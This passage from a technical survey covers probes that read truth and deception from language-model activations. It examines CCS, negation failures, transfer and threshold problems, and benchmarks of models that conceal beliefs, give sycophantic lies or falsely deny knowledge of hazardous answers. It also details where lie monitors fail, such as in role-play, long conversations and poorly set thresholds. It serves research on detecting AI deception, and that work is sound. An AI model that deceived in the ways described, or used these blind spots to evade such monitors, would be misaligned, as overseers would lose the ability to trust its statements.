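These limits leave open whether a better combination exists. The study's warning about silent failure depends less on which methods it tested. People most need these methods when they have no labels for the task, such as when detecting an AI system that breaks the law in ways humans would not notice. They may then not discover that a method is inadequate until it fails catastrophically.

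Someone who trained the combined probe on political statements could check its accuracy on the easy number comparisons and its CCS loss on the political statements. In the invented example, the probe that tracks political leaning is as accurate as the correct probe on the comparisons and has a lower CCS loss on the statements. Neither lowering the joint loss further nor adding more number comparisons would reveal the mistake.

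Canavan and colleagues therefore recommend testing new methods on datasets that deliberately include the difficulties expected in real use, and for which researchers know the answers. They caution that real tasks may involve difficulties that nobody has thought to include, even in their own datasets.

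## What would show that a probe reads a belief

Canavan and colleagues needed the correct labels to tell that their probes had followed political leaning. Someone without labels needs other evidence that a probe reads what the model represents as true. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for calling a representation a belief. They had earlier found that well-known probes failed on sentences containing "not".

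### The four criteria

| Criterion | What it requires | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The probe is mostly right about things the model should know | Compare its verdicts with labels on settled facts |
| Coherence | Its verdicts obey logic and survive rewording | Compare a statement with its negation, its paraphrases and its combinations with other statements |
| Uniformity | The same probe works on every subject | Train it on cities and test it on numbers |
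| Use | The model relies on the representation when it produces text | Alter the representation and see whether the answers change to match |

Representations can meet each criterion to different degrees. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that nothing inside a language model may meet the criteria well enough. If so, they think it would not be very useful to say that the model has beliefs.

They justify the accuracy requirement by comparing the researcher to someone interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter need not assume that the speaker understands monetary policy, but has to assume that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, because otherwise nothing would connect the speaker's words to the world. A probe should likewise get the obvious facts right before anyone uses it to look for a model's false beliefs.

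Researchers can check whether a probe's outputs are coherent even when they do not know the answer. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probe's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to one. If a probe gives one statement 0.9 and another 0.8, it should give "both are true" a probability between 0.7 and 0.8. It should also give the same score to "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup".

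Uniformity across subjects would justify using a probe on subjects without labels. A direction that means "true" for cities and "false" for numbers fails this test, because a user would not know which way to read it on a new subject. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a practical requirement. A model that seems to fail it might still track the truth piecemeal, in a way researchers cannot yet decode, and better tools could reveal a pattern that works across subjects.

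They illustrate use with a model that advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper. Researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. Changing the representation of "People" from plural to singular has an effect that is easy to check, since "is" should become more likely as the next word. The effect of changing a belief is often harder to predict, because it also depends on what the model is trying to do. A model that informs people and a model that deceives them would both do better with true beliefs, but they would write very different things.

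### Why accuracy is not enough

Researchers can measure accuracy only on statements that they can label without dispute, and on those statements truth coincides with many other properties. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) notes that a probe might detect whether a statement is true and easy to verify online, true and socially acceptable, or believed by most Westerners. A probe that detected any of these properties would have scored well on the paper's data. Disputed statements such as "We are morally responsible for our choices" might separate some of these properties from truth, but nobody can label them with confidence.

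A probe that detects only truth may still not read the model's belief. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and all their information comes from the uncle, but he believes the opposite and buys shares accordingly. The criteria include use because training could similarly produce a probe that extracts accurate verdicts from activations that the model itself uses differently or not at all.

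### The test on negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt two existing methods on LLaMA 30B, an early Meta model with 60 layers. One was Azaria and Mitchell's supervised probe, which is a small neural network instead of a linear probe. They trained it on statements about six subjects, such as animals and inventions, and tested it on a seventh. They then negated some of the test statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the probe's accuracy in per cent at three layers.

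| Test statements | Layer 60 | Layer 56 | Layer 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.6 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| Negated facts | 40.8 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Negated facts, after training that included negated company statements | 52.6 | 56.8 | 60.1 |
| Companies | 72.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| Negated company statements | 55.5 | 46.0 | 43.1 |
| Negated company statements, after training that included negated facts | 56.7 | 62.9 | 59.6 |

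About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give roughly 50%. When the training data contained no negations, five of the six scores were below that. The probes had apparently learned something that accompanies truth in plain statements but not in negated ones. The extra training helped only a little, even though it also included the plain versions of the test statements.

The unsupervised method was CCS, trained on pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". It reached a very low loss, but its accuracy was 50% to 57% on a measure with a minimum of 50%. At the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for plain statements and 0.035 for negated ones, so the probe had mostly learned to detect "not". Subtracting the average of each group of statements should have prevented this, but the probe behind these figures had a hidden layer, and a nonlinear probe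 can use other differences between two groups with the same average. Linear probes were about as inaccurate, so the hidden layer does not explain the whole failure.

The CCS loss also hides degrees of belief because it penalises uncertainty. If a model represents a statement as 60% likely, a probe that outputs 0.6 for the statement and 0.4 for its negation has a loss of 0.16, while one that outputs 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.0001. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that CCS could at best reveal which statements a model accepts, not how strongly it accepts them.

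Like Farquhar and colleagues, they argue that consistency cannot distinguish truth from other properties. For example, a probe could be consistent while tracking "true and commonly believed", because the probabilities of this and its negation, "false or not commonly believed", add up to one. Testing the probe against the other rules of probability would exclude some properties, but many would remain.

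### Whether a text predictor can have beliefs

These failures would matter less if language models could not have beliefs. In 2021, Bender and colleagues described the models as "stochastic parrots" that combine words without reference to meaning. Shanahan argued in 2022 that a model that only predicts the next word has no notion of truth.

Levinstein and Herrmann reply that both arguments confuse a system's goal with its means of reaching it. An investor may care only about making money, but she still needs beliefs about companies to do it. Evolution selected people for reproduction, not for accuracy, yet people track the truth in many areas because doing so is useful. Distinguishing true statements from false ones could likewise help a model predict text.

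This shows that a text predictor could have beliefs, but not that any existing model does. Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge that some environments put little pressure on a system to form accurate beliefs, or any beliefs. They regard the question as largely empirical and suggest an experiment with known chances. The prompt would describe an urn containing six yellow balls and four purple ones, and a random draw from it. A probe that reads degrees of belief should then give "The ball drawn is purple" a probability of 0.4. Such examples are easy to write, and they test the probe on cases where the model should be uncertain.

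### Better layers, data and models

Defenders of probing can reply that the 2023 experiments used the wrong layers, too few negated statements and an early model. The three layers tested were all among the last nine of 60, whereas later studies usually detected truth more clearly in layers nearer the middle.

There is also good evidence that the training data was at fault. The supervised probes tested on negated facts had trained on about 16,000 plain statements and only 550 negated ones, or about 3%. The earlier example based on *Truth is Universal* had a general truth direction g and a direction p that reverses in negated statements. With this training mixture, the difference of means would be g + 0.93p, and a true negated statement would score about −1.1, hardly better than the −1.25 it gets with no negated statements in training. The actual probes were neural networks, so the calculation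 is only a rough guide, but it suggests why 550 examples made so little difference.

*Truth is Universal* balanced affirmative and negated statements and tested each probe on a topic left out of its training. The general truth direction separated true from false statements with AUROCs close to 1, whether or not they were negated. It also worked on German translations and on statements joined with "and" or "or", though the training data included neither. In more realistic scenarios where the model itself produced lies, a classifier built on the two directions classified 94% of cases correctly.

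This does not seem to require a larger model, since the same two directions appeared in Llama 2 13B, which is less than half the size of LLaMA 30B. Newer training may still have helped. Together, the results show that researchers can fix the problem with negation.

Levinstein and Herrmann expected more negated examples to produce better probes, but they objected that each such fix removes only one of the properties that coincide with truth. In a discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a reader similarly asked whether the general direction is a feature the model uses or a mixture of several other features. A mixture could match truth on every statement tested so far and fail on others.

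*Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) reports one such failure. Probes trained on statements or short conversations did very poorly on longer conversations in which the lie came before the end. Adding a fixed closing sentence that asked the model to think about truths and lies improved the results significantly. Levinstein and Herrmann had similarly suggested prompting the model to consider whether a sentence is true, in the hope that this would make its representation of truth easier to find.

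### How the preceding text changes a probe's verdict

In conversations, a statement usually follows other statements that bear on it. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) studies how a probe's score for one sentence (the hypothesis) changes with the sentences before it (the premises). In one example, the prompt contains the picture description "Four children are playing in some water", labeled as correct or incorrect. The probe then scores the claim that the children are wet. A second dataset uses school science questions, where the model may already know the facts.

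The experiments covered four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters and used probes trained with CCS, a new variant of CCS, logistic regression and the difference of means. The table shows average probabilities for Llama 2 7B from logistic regression trained on examples that included premises.

| What comes before the hypothesis | Science questions | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| No premise | 0.50 | 0.51 |
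| Supporting premise, called correct | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Supporting premise, called incorrect | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Contradicting premise, called correct | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Contradicting premise, called incorrect | 0.40 | 0.19 |

Supporting premises raised the probability and contradicting ones lowered it, as expected if the probe reads a belief that takes the text into account. Probes trained without premises responded the same way, but less strongly. Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe did better than chance and was also unaffected by the premises. If these probes read beliefs, they read what the model represents as true given the preceding text, not an opinion that stays the same in every prompt.

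The researchers scored premises that moved the probability in the wrong direction, and also defined four kinds of consistency error. Two concern text that should have no effect: a premise replaced by random letters, and a real but unrelated premise. They measured each effect relative to that of the proper premise:

error = |p(H after irrelevant text) − p(H alone)| / |p(H after the premise) − p(H alone)|

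Suppose a hypothesis scores 0.5 alone, 0.9 after its premise and 0.7 after an unrelated sentence. The unrelated sentence moves the score by 0.2 and the premise moves it by 0.4, so the error is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. For logistic regression on the science questions, the error was 0.52 with random letters and 0.58 with unrelated premises. When the probe was trained without premises, these errors rose to 1.04 and 0.90, so irrelevant text moved the score about as much as relevant evidence did. The larger Llama model did not consistently have lower errors.

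The other two errors concern premises that the prompt calls incorrect. If the model trusts the prompt, a supporting premise that the prompt calls incorrect should not make the hypothesis more likely. If the model relies on its own judgement of the premise, the prompt's label should make no difference. No probe whose verdicts depend on premises can avoid both errors. In its later layers, an instruction-tuned version of OLMo leaned further towards trusting the prompt than the untuned version did.

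Neither policy fits both columns of the table. On the science questions, where the model could have relied on its own knowledge, calling a supporting premise incorrect lowered the probability from 0.92 to 0.60. On the pictures, which the model could not see, the same change lowered it only from 0.90 to 0.81. A rejected description may still hint at what a picture contains, but the probe may also have responded more to related words than to what the prompt asserted.

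Schouten and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the direction that the probe reads. They altered a premise's activation in Llama 2 13B and measured the probability that the probe assigned to the hypothesis, whereas Marks and Tegmark had altered activations and measured the model's answers. Pushing premises towards falsehood lowered the probability of hypotheses they supported and raised the probability of those they contradicted. This is evidence that the model uses the direction when it draws inferences. But the largest change was about ten percentage points, while adding a supporting premise to the prompt raised the probability by 35 to 40 points, so much of the premise's influence probably reached the hypothesis by other routes.

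### When the probe and the model's answer disagree

Another way to evaluate a probe is to examine the cases in which it contradicts the model. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, give the question "Is Sting a police officer?", to which a model answered "yes" with a probability of 0.7 while a linear probe judged that answer wrong. It is tempting to say that the model knew better and lied, but the study distinguishes three explanations:

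| Explanation | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Unsure | Wrong but confident |
| Heterogeneity | More accurate on some questions | More accurate on others |
| "Deception" | Right and confident | Wrong but confident |

The paper puts "deception" in quotation marks because it makes no claim about intent. It compares probes with the models' answers in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two older models, on three sets of questions. Confabulation and heterogeneity accounted for most of the disagreements. On BoolQ (general yes-or-no questions) and SciQ (science exam questions), the model's answer was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse, and confident contradictions were rare. "Deception" occurred in a significant number of cases only on CREAK, a set of true and false claims, where the probes also made many errors.

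Even the disagreements on CREAK may be due to the prompt. GPT-J's answers were only 50.4% accurate there, compared with 71.0% for the probe, and the researchers think a better prompt would probably have changed the pattern of disagreements.

Much of the probes' advantage came from calibration, meaning that their confidence matched how often they were right. The probes had also learned from many labelled examples, while the models answered without any. After fine-tuning on correct answers, GPT2-XL beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK but did 1.7 points worse on BoolQ.

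On SciQ, GPT-J's answers were 84.1% accurate and the probe was 88.6% accurate, but a weighted average of their probabilities reached 90.5%. The answers therefore contained information that the linear probe missed. This would be surprising if the probe captured all of the model's knowledge and the answers only distorted it.

These frequencies show that a disagreement between the probe and the model is not enough to establish a hidden belief. Anyone who claims to have found one should at least check that the probe is confident, and that it is usually right when it contradicts the model that confidently. The frequencies do not indicate how often current models assert what they represent as false, since neither model had been given a reason to do so.

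### What each test can rule out

| Test | What it can rule out | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on settled facts | A feature unrelated to truth | "True and easy to verify" |
| Coherence across negations and combinations | How likely the wording is | What most people believe |
| Uniformity across subjects | A quirk of one dataset | How plausible a claim sounds to an informed reader |
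| Use | Information that the model stores but ignores | A feature that helps the model predict what people write |

Passing all four tests is much better evidence than passing one, but a probe that reads expected human agreement might also pass them all. Suppose the probe reports the share of people who would accept a statement. On settled facts most people are right, so the probe is accurate. It can also be coherent. If 60 people in 100 accept A, 50 accept B and 40 accept both, then 70 accept at least one of them, as the rules of probability require. This holds for any set of statements as long as each person's own beliefs are consistent. The probe could be uniform, because people have opinions on every subject. Such a feature would also help a model predict human writing, so a model trained on that writing may well use it.

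This probe would act as a human simulator, meaning it would track what people believe rather than what the model believes. Testing it on common misconceptions could reveal this if the model represents them as false, but the test only works for misconceptions that someone has already recognized as mistakes.

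## Testing a probe outside its training examples

A transfer test measures how well a probe works on examples that differ from its training data in ways the researcher has chosen. Before scoring the test, the researcher has to decide whether the probe should detect falsehoods, lies or deception, because a reply can be one of these without being the others. That choice determines which of the probe's verdicts count as correct.

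### Truth, lies and deception

A truth probe should separate true statements from false ones, whoever makes them. A lie probe should flag a model's statement if the model represents it as false. A deception probe should flag an attempt to give someone a false belief, which can succeed even if every statement is true.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a flat-earther in a comedy sketch, and it says "The Earth is flat." The first row of the table lists three different labels for this reply, all of them correct.

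| Reply | Truth label | Lie label | Deception label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Earth is flat", in a sketch the user asked for | False | Lie | Not deceptive |
| "France are the reigning champions", from a model trained before the 2022 final | False | Not a lie | Not deceptive |
| "This car has never failed an inspection", from a model that knows nobody has inspected it | True | Not a lie | Deceptive |

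Whether the first row's label, "lie", is correct depends on the definition. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie, even if the statement suits the role. They chose this definition because the user reads the same false content whatever the model's reason for writing it. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) don't require an intent to deceive either, but the model must hold the contrary belief in the context where it makes the statement. Ren and colleagues do require intent, so by their definition the sketch contains no lie.

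Sometimes the text of a reply doesn't show whether the reply is deceptive. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* describes a test set called AI Liar, in which each honest example is paired with a deceptive one that has the same question and answer. Only the system prompt, the background instructions that come before the conversation, makes one of them deceptive. A probe that responded only to whether the answer was true would score both examples the same and get an AUROC of 0.5, which would be a failure for a deception probe but not for a truth probe.

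### Designing the test

The usual first step is to hold out whole subjects, but this is a weak test if the format stays the same. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on a small Qwen model's honest answers and lies about 12 geography facts, then tested it on science and history. The AUROC was 1 on both, as it was for every other pairing of the three subjects. But the lies may have shared a surface structure across all three, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned that structure instead of anything about deception.

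When a probe fails, the researcher needs to know whether the problem is in the probe or in the activations. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, a benchmark of hallucinated answers, which is worse than guessing. A probe trained on HaluEval itself scored 0.99, so the activations did separate hallucinated answers from correct ones, although a score that high could partly reflect differences in style.

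A successful probe also needs a control. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers and trained four kinds of probe on the resulting activations. The probes' AUROCs on statements about animals were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1 for the real model, so their success on the real model depended on its trained weights.

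The next step is to break the link between truth and anything that usually accompanies it, such as how likely the text is. The researcher can make the two unrelated in the test set or reverse their relationship:

| Truth and likelihood in the test set | AUROC of a probe that detects truth | AUROC of a probe that detects likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Always agree | 1 | 1 |
| Unrelated | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always disagree | 1 | 0 |

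Reversal is the most informative case. An AUROC of 0.5 could come from a probe that detects nothing, while a score near 0 means the probe responds strongly to likelihood or to something else the researcher reversed along with it.

The test examples should vary in format too. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* compared probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts about cities, the two sets of probes had almost perpendicular directions in the early and middle layers, and at some layers the bare-statement probes did much worse on statements that followed the question. Adding a question could also help probes transfer between topics. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred only weakly to statements about cities when both were bare, but averaged 0.96 when the prompt asked for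 a verdict.

Probes need a separate test of whether they generalise from easy examples to hard ones. The same study used claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. On lists of five cities, a probe trained on five-city lists reached an AUROC of 0.82, while a probe trained on two-city lists reached only 0.57, even though both tasks relied on the same knowledge. The model has to count to check a list of five, but can check a list of two by comparing two facts.

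The test should include the same claim spoken by the default assistant and by characters who would accept or reject it. The researcher should choose the layer, sign and threshold before looking at the test labels, because someone using the probe would not have those labels.

### A good ranking with a useless threshold

A probe with a perfect AUROC can still fail in a new domain if its threshold was chosen on other data. Suppose a researcher sets a lie probe's threshold at 2, the score at which it flags 1% of ordinary replies. In the new domain, four honest replies score 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, and four lies score 0.7, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5. The AUROC is 1 because every lie scores above every honest reply, but the probe catches none of the lies because they all score below 2.

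Balanced accuracy does reveal the problem. It averages the share of lies flagged and the share of honest replies passed, which here gives (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, the same as guessing. A threshold of 0.65 would separate the scores perfectly, but finding it requires labels from the new domain.

Cooney and colleagues found a milder version of this in 13 models that they had trained to conceal something, such as a belief about the user's gender. They set each threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of replies to ordinary instructions. A probe design from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had an AUROC of 0.75, but its balanced accuracy at these thresholds was only 0.52. Apollo's original study had reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while flagging 1% of honest ones, but Cooney and colleagues found an error in the code that had set the threshold. After the correction,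 the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies.

Even with the right threshold, a false alarm rate of 1% may be too high. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, 100,000 replies contain 100 lies. A probe that catches 73% of them and flags 1% of the honest replies will raise 73 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 7% of its alarms will be correct.

### From simple statements to logic and question answering

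Bao and colleagues ran one of the broader transfer studies, with eight Llama models and four kinds of probe. They trained the probes on plain statements about six subjects and tested them on the negated versions. A probe passed on a subject if its AUROC was above 0.5. The probes failed on all six subjects in Llama 2 7B, passed on four in Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, and passed on five in Llama 3.1 70B. They passed on all six only in the instruction-tuned version of the 70B model. The kind of probe also made little difference in the more capable models.

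Bao and colleagues conclude that not all models have a consistent truth direction and that more capable models represent truth more consistently. The trend is plausible, but the test does not establish that the weaker models lack such a direction. Other researchers found one in Llama 2 13B by training on plain and negated statements together. The choice of layer may also matter. Bao and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B at layer 12. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that at this layer, the general truth direction and the one that reverses under negation each account for about a third of the truth-related variation, while a few layers later the general direction dominates. Passing the test is not strong evidence of a consistent truth direction either, since an AUROC of 0.55 was enough to pass.

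The remaining tests used Llama 3.1 8B and probes trained on plain and negated statements. The probes transferred to statements joined with "and" or "or", although on three subjects they did better with "and" than with "or". They also transferred to multiple-choice exam questions and to trivia. Their AUROC generally improved when the prompt included a few solved examples, and examples with wrong answers helped almost as much as correct ones. This suggests the probes responded to the final answer rather than the general truthfulness of the prompt. Surprisingly, probes trained on simple statements generally did better on the exam questions than probes trained on exam questions.

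In a practical trial, Bao and colleagues used a probe to filter the model's own trivia answers, of which 55.3% were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. It therefore kept about 93% of the correct answers but removed only about 35% of the wrong ones. Raising the threshold above the 0.5 they used would have removed more wrong answers, but also more correct ones.

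### The truthfulness spectrum

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* argues that a model may have a general truth direction even if a probe fails to transfer to new domains. It proposes that a model can have several directions at once, including some that separate true from false in every domain, some that do so in a few, and some that do so in only one. A probe trained on one domain may learn a mixture of these and therefore fail in others.

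The researchers tested this mainly on Llama 3.3 70B with FLEED, a dataset named for the initials of the five kinds of truth it covers: fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"), logical, empirical, ethical and definitional. The ethical part has 4,000 examples from an earlier dataset. Each of the others has about 1,200 statements, which Gemini 3 Pro wrote in true and false pairs.

They added two sets of lies. For the first, sycophantic lies, they asked the model science and maths questions to find its normal answers. They then asked again with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer, and selected the cases where the model switched to that answer. They paired each with a case that had the same question and biography, but in which the user preferred a different answer and the model kept its own. The second set, which they call expectation-inverted, used the prompt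 "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." Since the user expected falsehoods, the researchers labelled true statements as lies.

Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four and on some earlier tests of deception. On the sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies, their AUROC was only about 0.55. The probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each domain as a probe trained on that domain alone, but this did not test transfer because its training data included examples from every domain.

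The labels on the expectation-inverted set also make it doubtful that this joint probe's direction represents truth. The probe has to separate true statements from false ones in the FLEED examples, but score the true statements as lies in the expectation-inverted examples. A pure truth probe would fail completely on the inverted examples, so the joint probe must be using something more, such as whether the statement fits what the user asked for.

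The study also offers a better way to compare probes than the ordinary cosine similarity, which Azizian and colleagues used to argue that each task has its own truth direction. It weights the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the activations in the test domain:

similarity = (w_A · Σ w_B) / √((w_A · Σ w_A)(w_B · Σ w_B))

For example, suppose two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the activations have a variance of 100 along the first entry and 1 along the second. The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8, so the probes appear nearly opposite. Weighting each entry by its variance gives (100 − 9) / (100 + 9) = 0.83, because the entry on which the probes disagree hardly varies. Across pairs of domains, the weighted similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer performance, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

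This is less surprising than it sounds, because the weighted similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test examples. If the second probe is almost perfect on those examples, as the in-domain probes were, another probe whose scores correlate closely with it will also do well. The measure also can't predict transfer to an unlabelled domain, because training the second probe takes labels from that domain.

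To show that general and specific directions coexist, the researchers trained a probe on all the domains. They then removed its direction v (scaled to length 1) from every activation h by replacing h with h − (h · v)v, and trained another probe on the results. Repeating this gave several perpendicular directions, each accurate in every domain. After removing these and other directions that several domains shared, they still found directions that were accurate in one domain and close to chance in the rest.

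It is less clear that the model uses the general direction. Adding a domain-specific direction to Llama 3.1 8B's activations as it processed factual questions raised the log probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one by 0.05 on average, while adding the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, since a change of 0.05 alters the odds by about 5%. The general direction may be good enough for monitoring, but it does not clearly meet Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that the model use the representation.

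Sycophancy may be a special case created by the training that turns a base model into a chat model. Probes trained on four of the FLEED categories detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base 70B model, which was trained only to predict text, but only 0.62 in the chat version.

### Characters who assert falsehoods

Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who reject established facts. Their 15 characters included a conspiracy theorist, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. They asked Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models roughly 100 questions per character, once in character and once as the default assistant. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly as the assistant and incorrectly in character. A person checked the resulting 8,916 replies.

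In the first version of the test, each reply followed its own system prompt. A probe could then succeed by detecting the prompt, since every false reply came after an instruction to play a character. In the second version, the researchers placed both replies after the same character prompt, so that only the reply differed. They also built three sets that reverse the relationship between truth and one other feature:

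- **Likelihood:** the prompt contains wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, which makes another wrong answer more likely.
- **Persona belief:** the model plays someone who privately believes a falsehood, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but has no instruction to express it.
- **Compliance:** the model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, and the wrong one, "[11]", follows it.

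The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The first row is the original truth probe, and the second adapts it to chat.

| What the probe was trained on | Replies after their own prompts | Replies after the same character prompt | Compliance reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements on their own | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as replies in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
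| Identical facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Honest and deceptive replies by role-played characters | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| The new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Von Klinski and colleagues attribute the failures to training data in which truth correlates with following instructions or with likely text. The comparison alone does not prove this, because the earlier probes also read different tokens. The new probe is better evidence. Its training data is like that in the second row, but adds a topic and questions on which the system prompt demands the wrong answer. On these questions, the correct answer disobeys the prompt and is very unlikely as text. The researchers note that the probe's perfect score for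 compliance is expected, since they designed the training data to produce it. Its improvement from 0.885 to 0.976 on the characters is more impressive, because none of them appeared in training.

Other features that nobody has tested probably mislead probes too. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three reversed sets but only 0.171 when both replies followed the same character prompt. Every conversation was also a single question and answer, whereas models tend to drift into odd characters over long exchanges.

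This study and *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* label similar examples in opposite ways. If a model is supposed to be playing a dishonest person and makes a true statement, the spectrum study counts it as a lie, while von Klinski and colleagues count a true statement made in character as honest. A probe that passed one test would tend to fail the other. Von Klinski and colleagues' labels are better for finding out what the model represents as true.

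### Liars' Bench

The most extensive of these tests is Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025). *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) reports that it contains 72,863 lies and honest replies, all written by the four models under test. The replies span seven datasets, including one on insider trading and one with models trained to hide the user's gender. On most of the datasets, probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions had a balanced accuracy near chance at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary replies.

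In the hardest dataset, a model must say whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question. The model has already shown that it knows the answer, so a denial is a lie. In Llama 3.3 70B, the benchmark's own probe had an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies. A similar probe at the middle layer ranked the replies well but flagged no lies at the fixed threshold.

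A good ranking on this dataset may also be weak evidence that a probe detects lies. Almost all of the lies are denials, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues therefore picked out the replies that said exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. They built a direction from questions that the model could answer and questions that nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. This direction separated the lies from the identical honest replies in two models and narrowly in a third, but not in the fourth. A belief probe that scores each statement for truth should in principle separate them too, since "I do not know the answer" is false when the model is lying and true when it is honest.

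Some of the benchmark's labels may be wrong. Cooney and colleagues report labelling errors in its questions about hazardous knowledge. They also tested a model from the benchmark that was trained to believe that the user is male and to hide this. On tasks where the user's gender mattered, such as translating into a language with gendered verbs, it treated the user as male only 49% of the time. If the model doesn't consistently hold the belief, some of its denials may not be lies, and the benchmark would penalize a lie probe for correctly not flagging them.

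### One general probe or several targeted ones

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that deception is too varied for a single detector. It builds on the method behind the third row of the AUROC table, in which the same fact follows an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. The researcher cuts off the last few words of the fact, as in "The blue whale is the...", so that the text is neither true nor false and the probe must learn from the instruction's effect.

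The researchers trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. The researchers take this as evidence that the probes detect the intent to deceive. However, these shares depend on how widely they varied each factor, and they tried only three layers.

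They then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the probes on ten datasets:

| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Generic honest and dishonest instructions | 0.689 |
| The single best probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| The best targeted probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The last figure overstates what a user could achieve, because the researchers chose each winner by its score on the test itself. If 16 probes were equally good and their measured scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best would still score about 0.05 above average by luck. But luck does not explain all of the difference, because when Natarajan and colleagues chose a probe on half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On artificial examples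 of each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the generic one in 12 of 16 cases, though it was among the top three in only eight.

In one of their examples, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and a customer asks whether the company knew about software problems before two crashes. The generic probe flagged a truthful reply as deceptive, while a targeted probe, trained on instructions about overt lies, did not. They suggest that the generic probe may flag the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

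They advise deciding which kind of deception would do the most harm and training a probe for it. This is sensible for an organisation with a specific concern, such as a model hiding its capabilities. Running all the probes together would cover more kinds of deception but raise more false alarms. If each of 16 probes flags 1% of honest replies and their errors are independent, together they will flag about 15%.

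The alternative is to train one probe on many kinds of example. *The Confidence Manifold* trained probes on three datasets and tested them on a fourth. In Mistral 7B, this raised the AUROC by 0.42 on one dataset and 0.33 on another, compared with training on TruthfulQA alone. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe for Llama 3.3 70B on all the datasets in Liars' Bench except the one being tested. It reached an average AUROC of about 0.92, but this average leaves out the false denials of knowledge.

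## Collecting new labels when a probe fails

A builder who trains a probe on many kinds of examples still has to guess which kinds will matter, and the probe may fail where the guess was wrong. The natural response is to label examples from the setting where it failed and retrain the probe. How much this helps depends more on which examples the builder labels than on how many.

### The relabelling loop

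A builder can repeat the following steps:

1. Find a setting where the probe fails, by comparing its verdicts with a small labelled sample.
2. Identify the feature that the probe followed instead of truth.
3. Collect examples on which that feature and truth disagree.
4. Label them.
5. Retrain the probe on the old and new examples together.
6. Test it in a setting that played no part in the earlier steps. If it fails there, go back to step 2 and reserve another setting for the next test.

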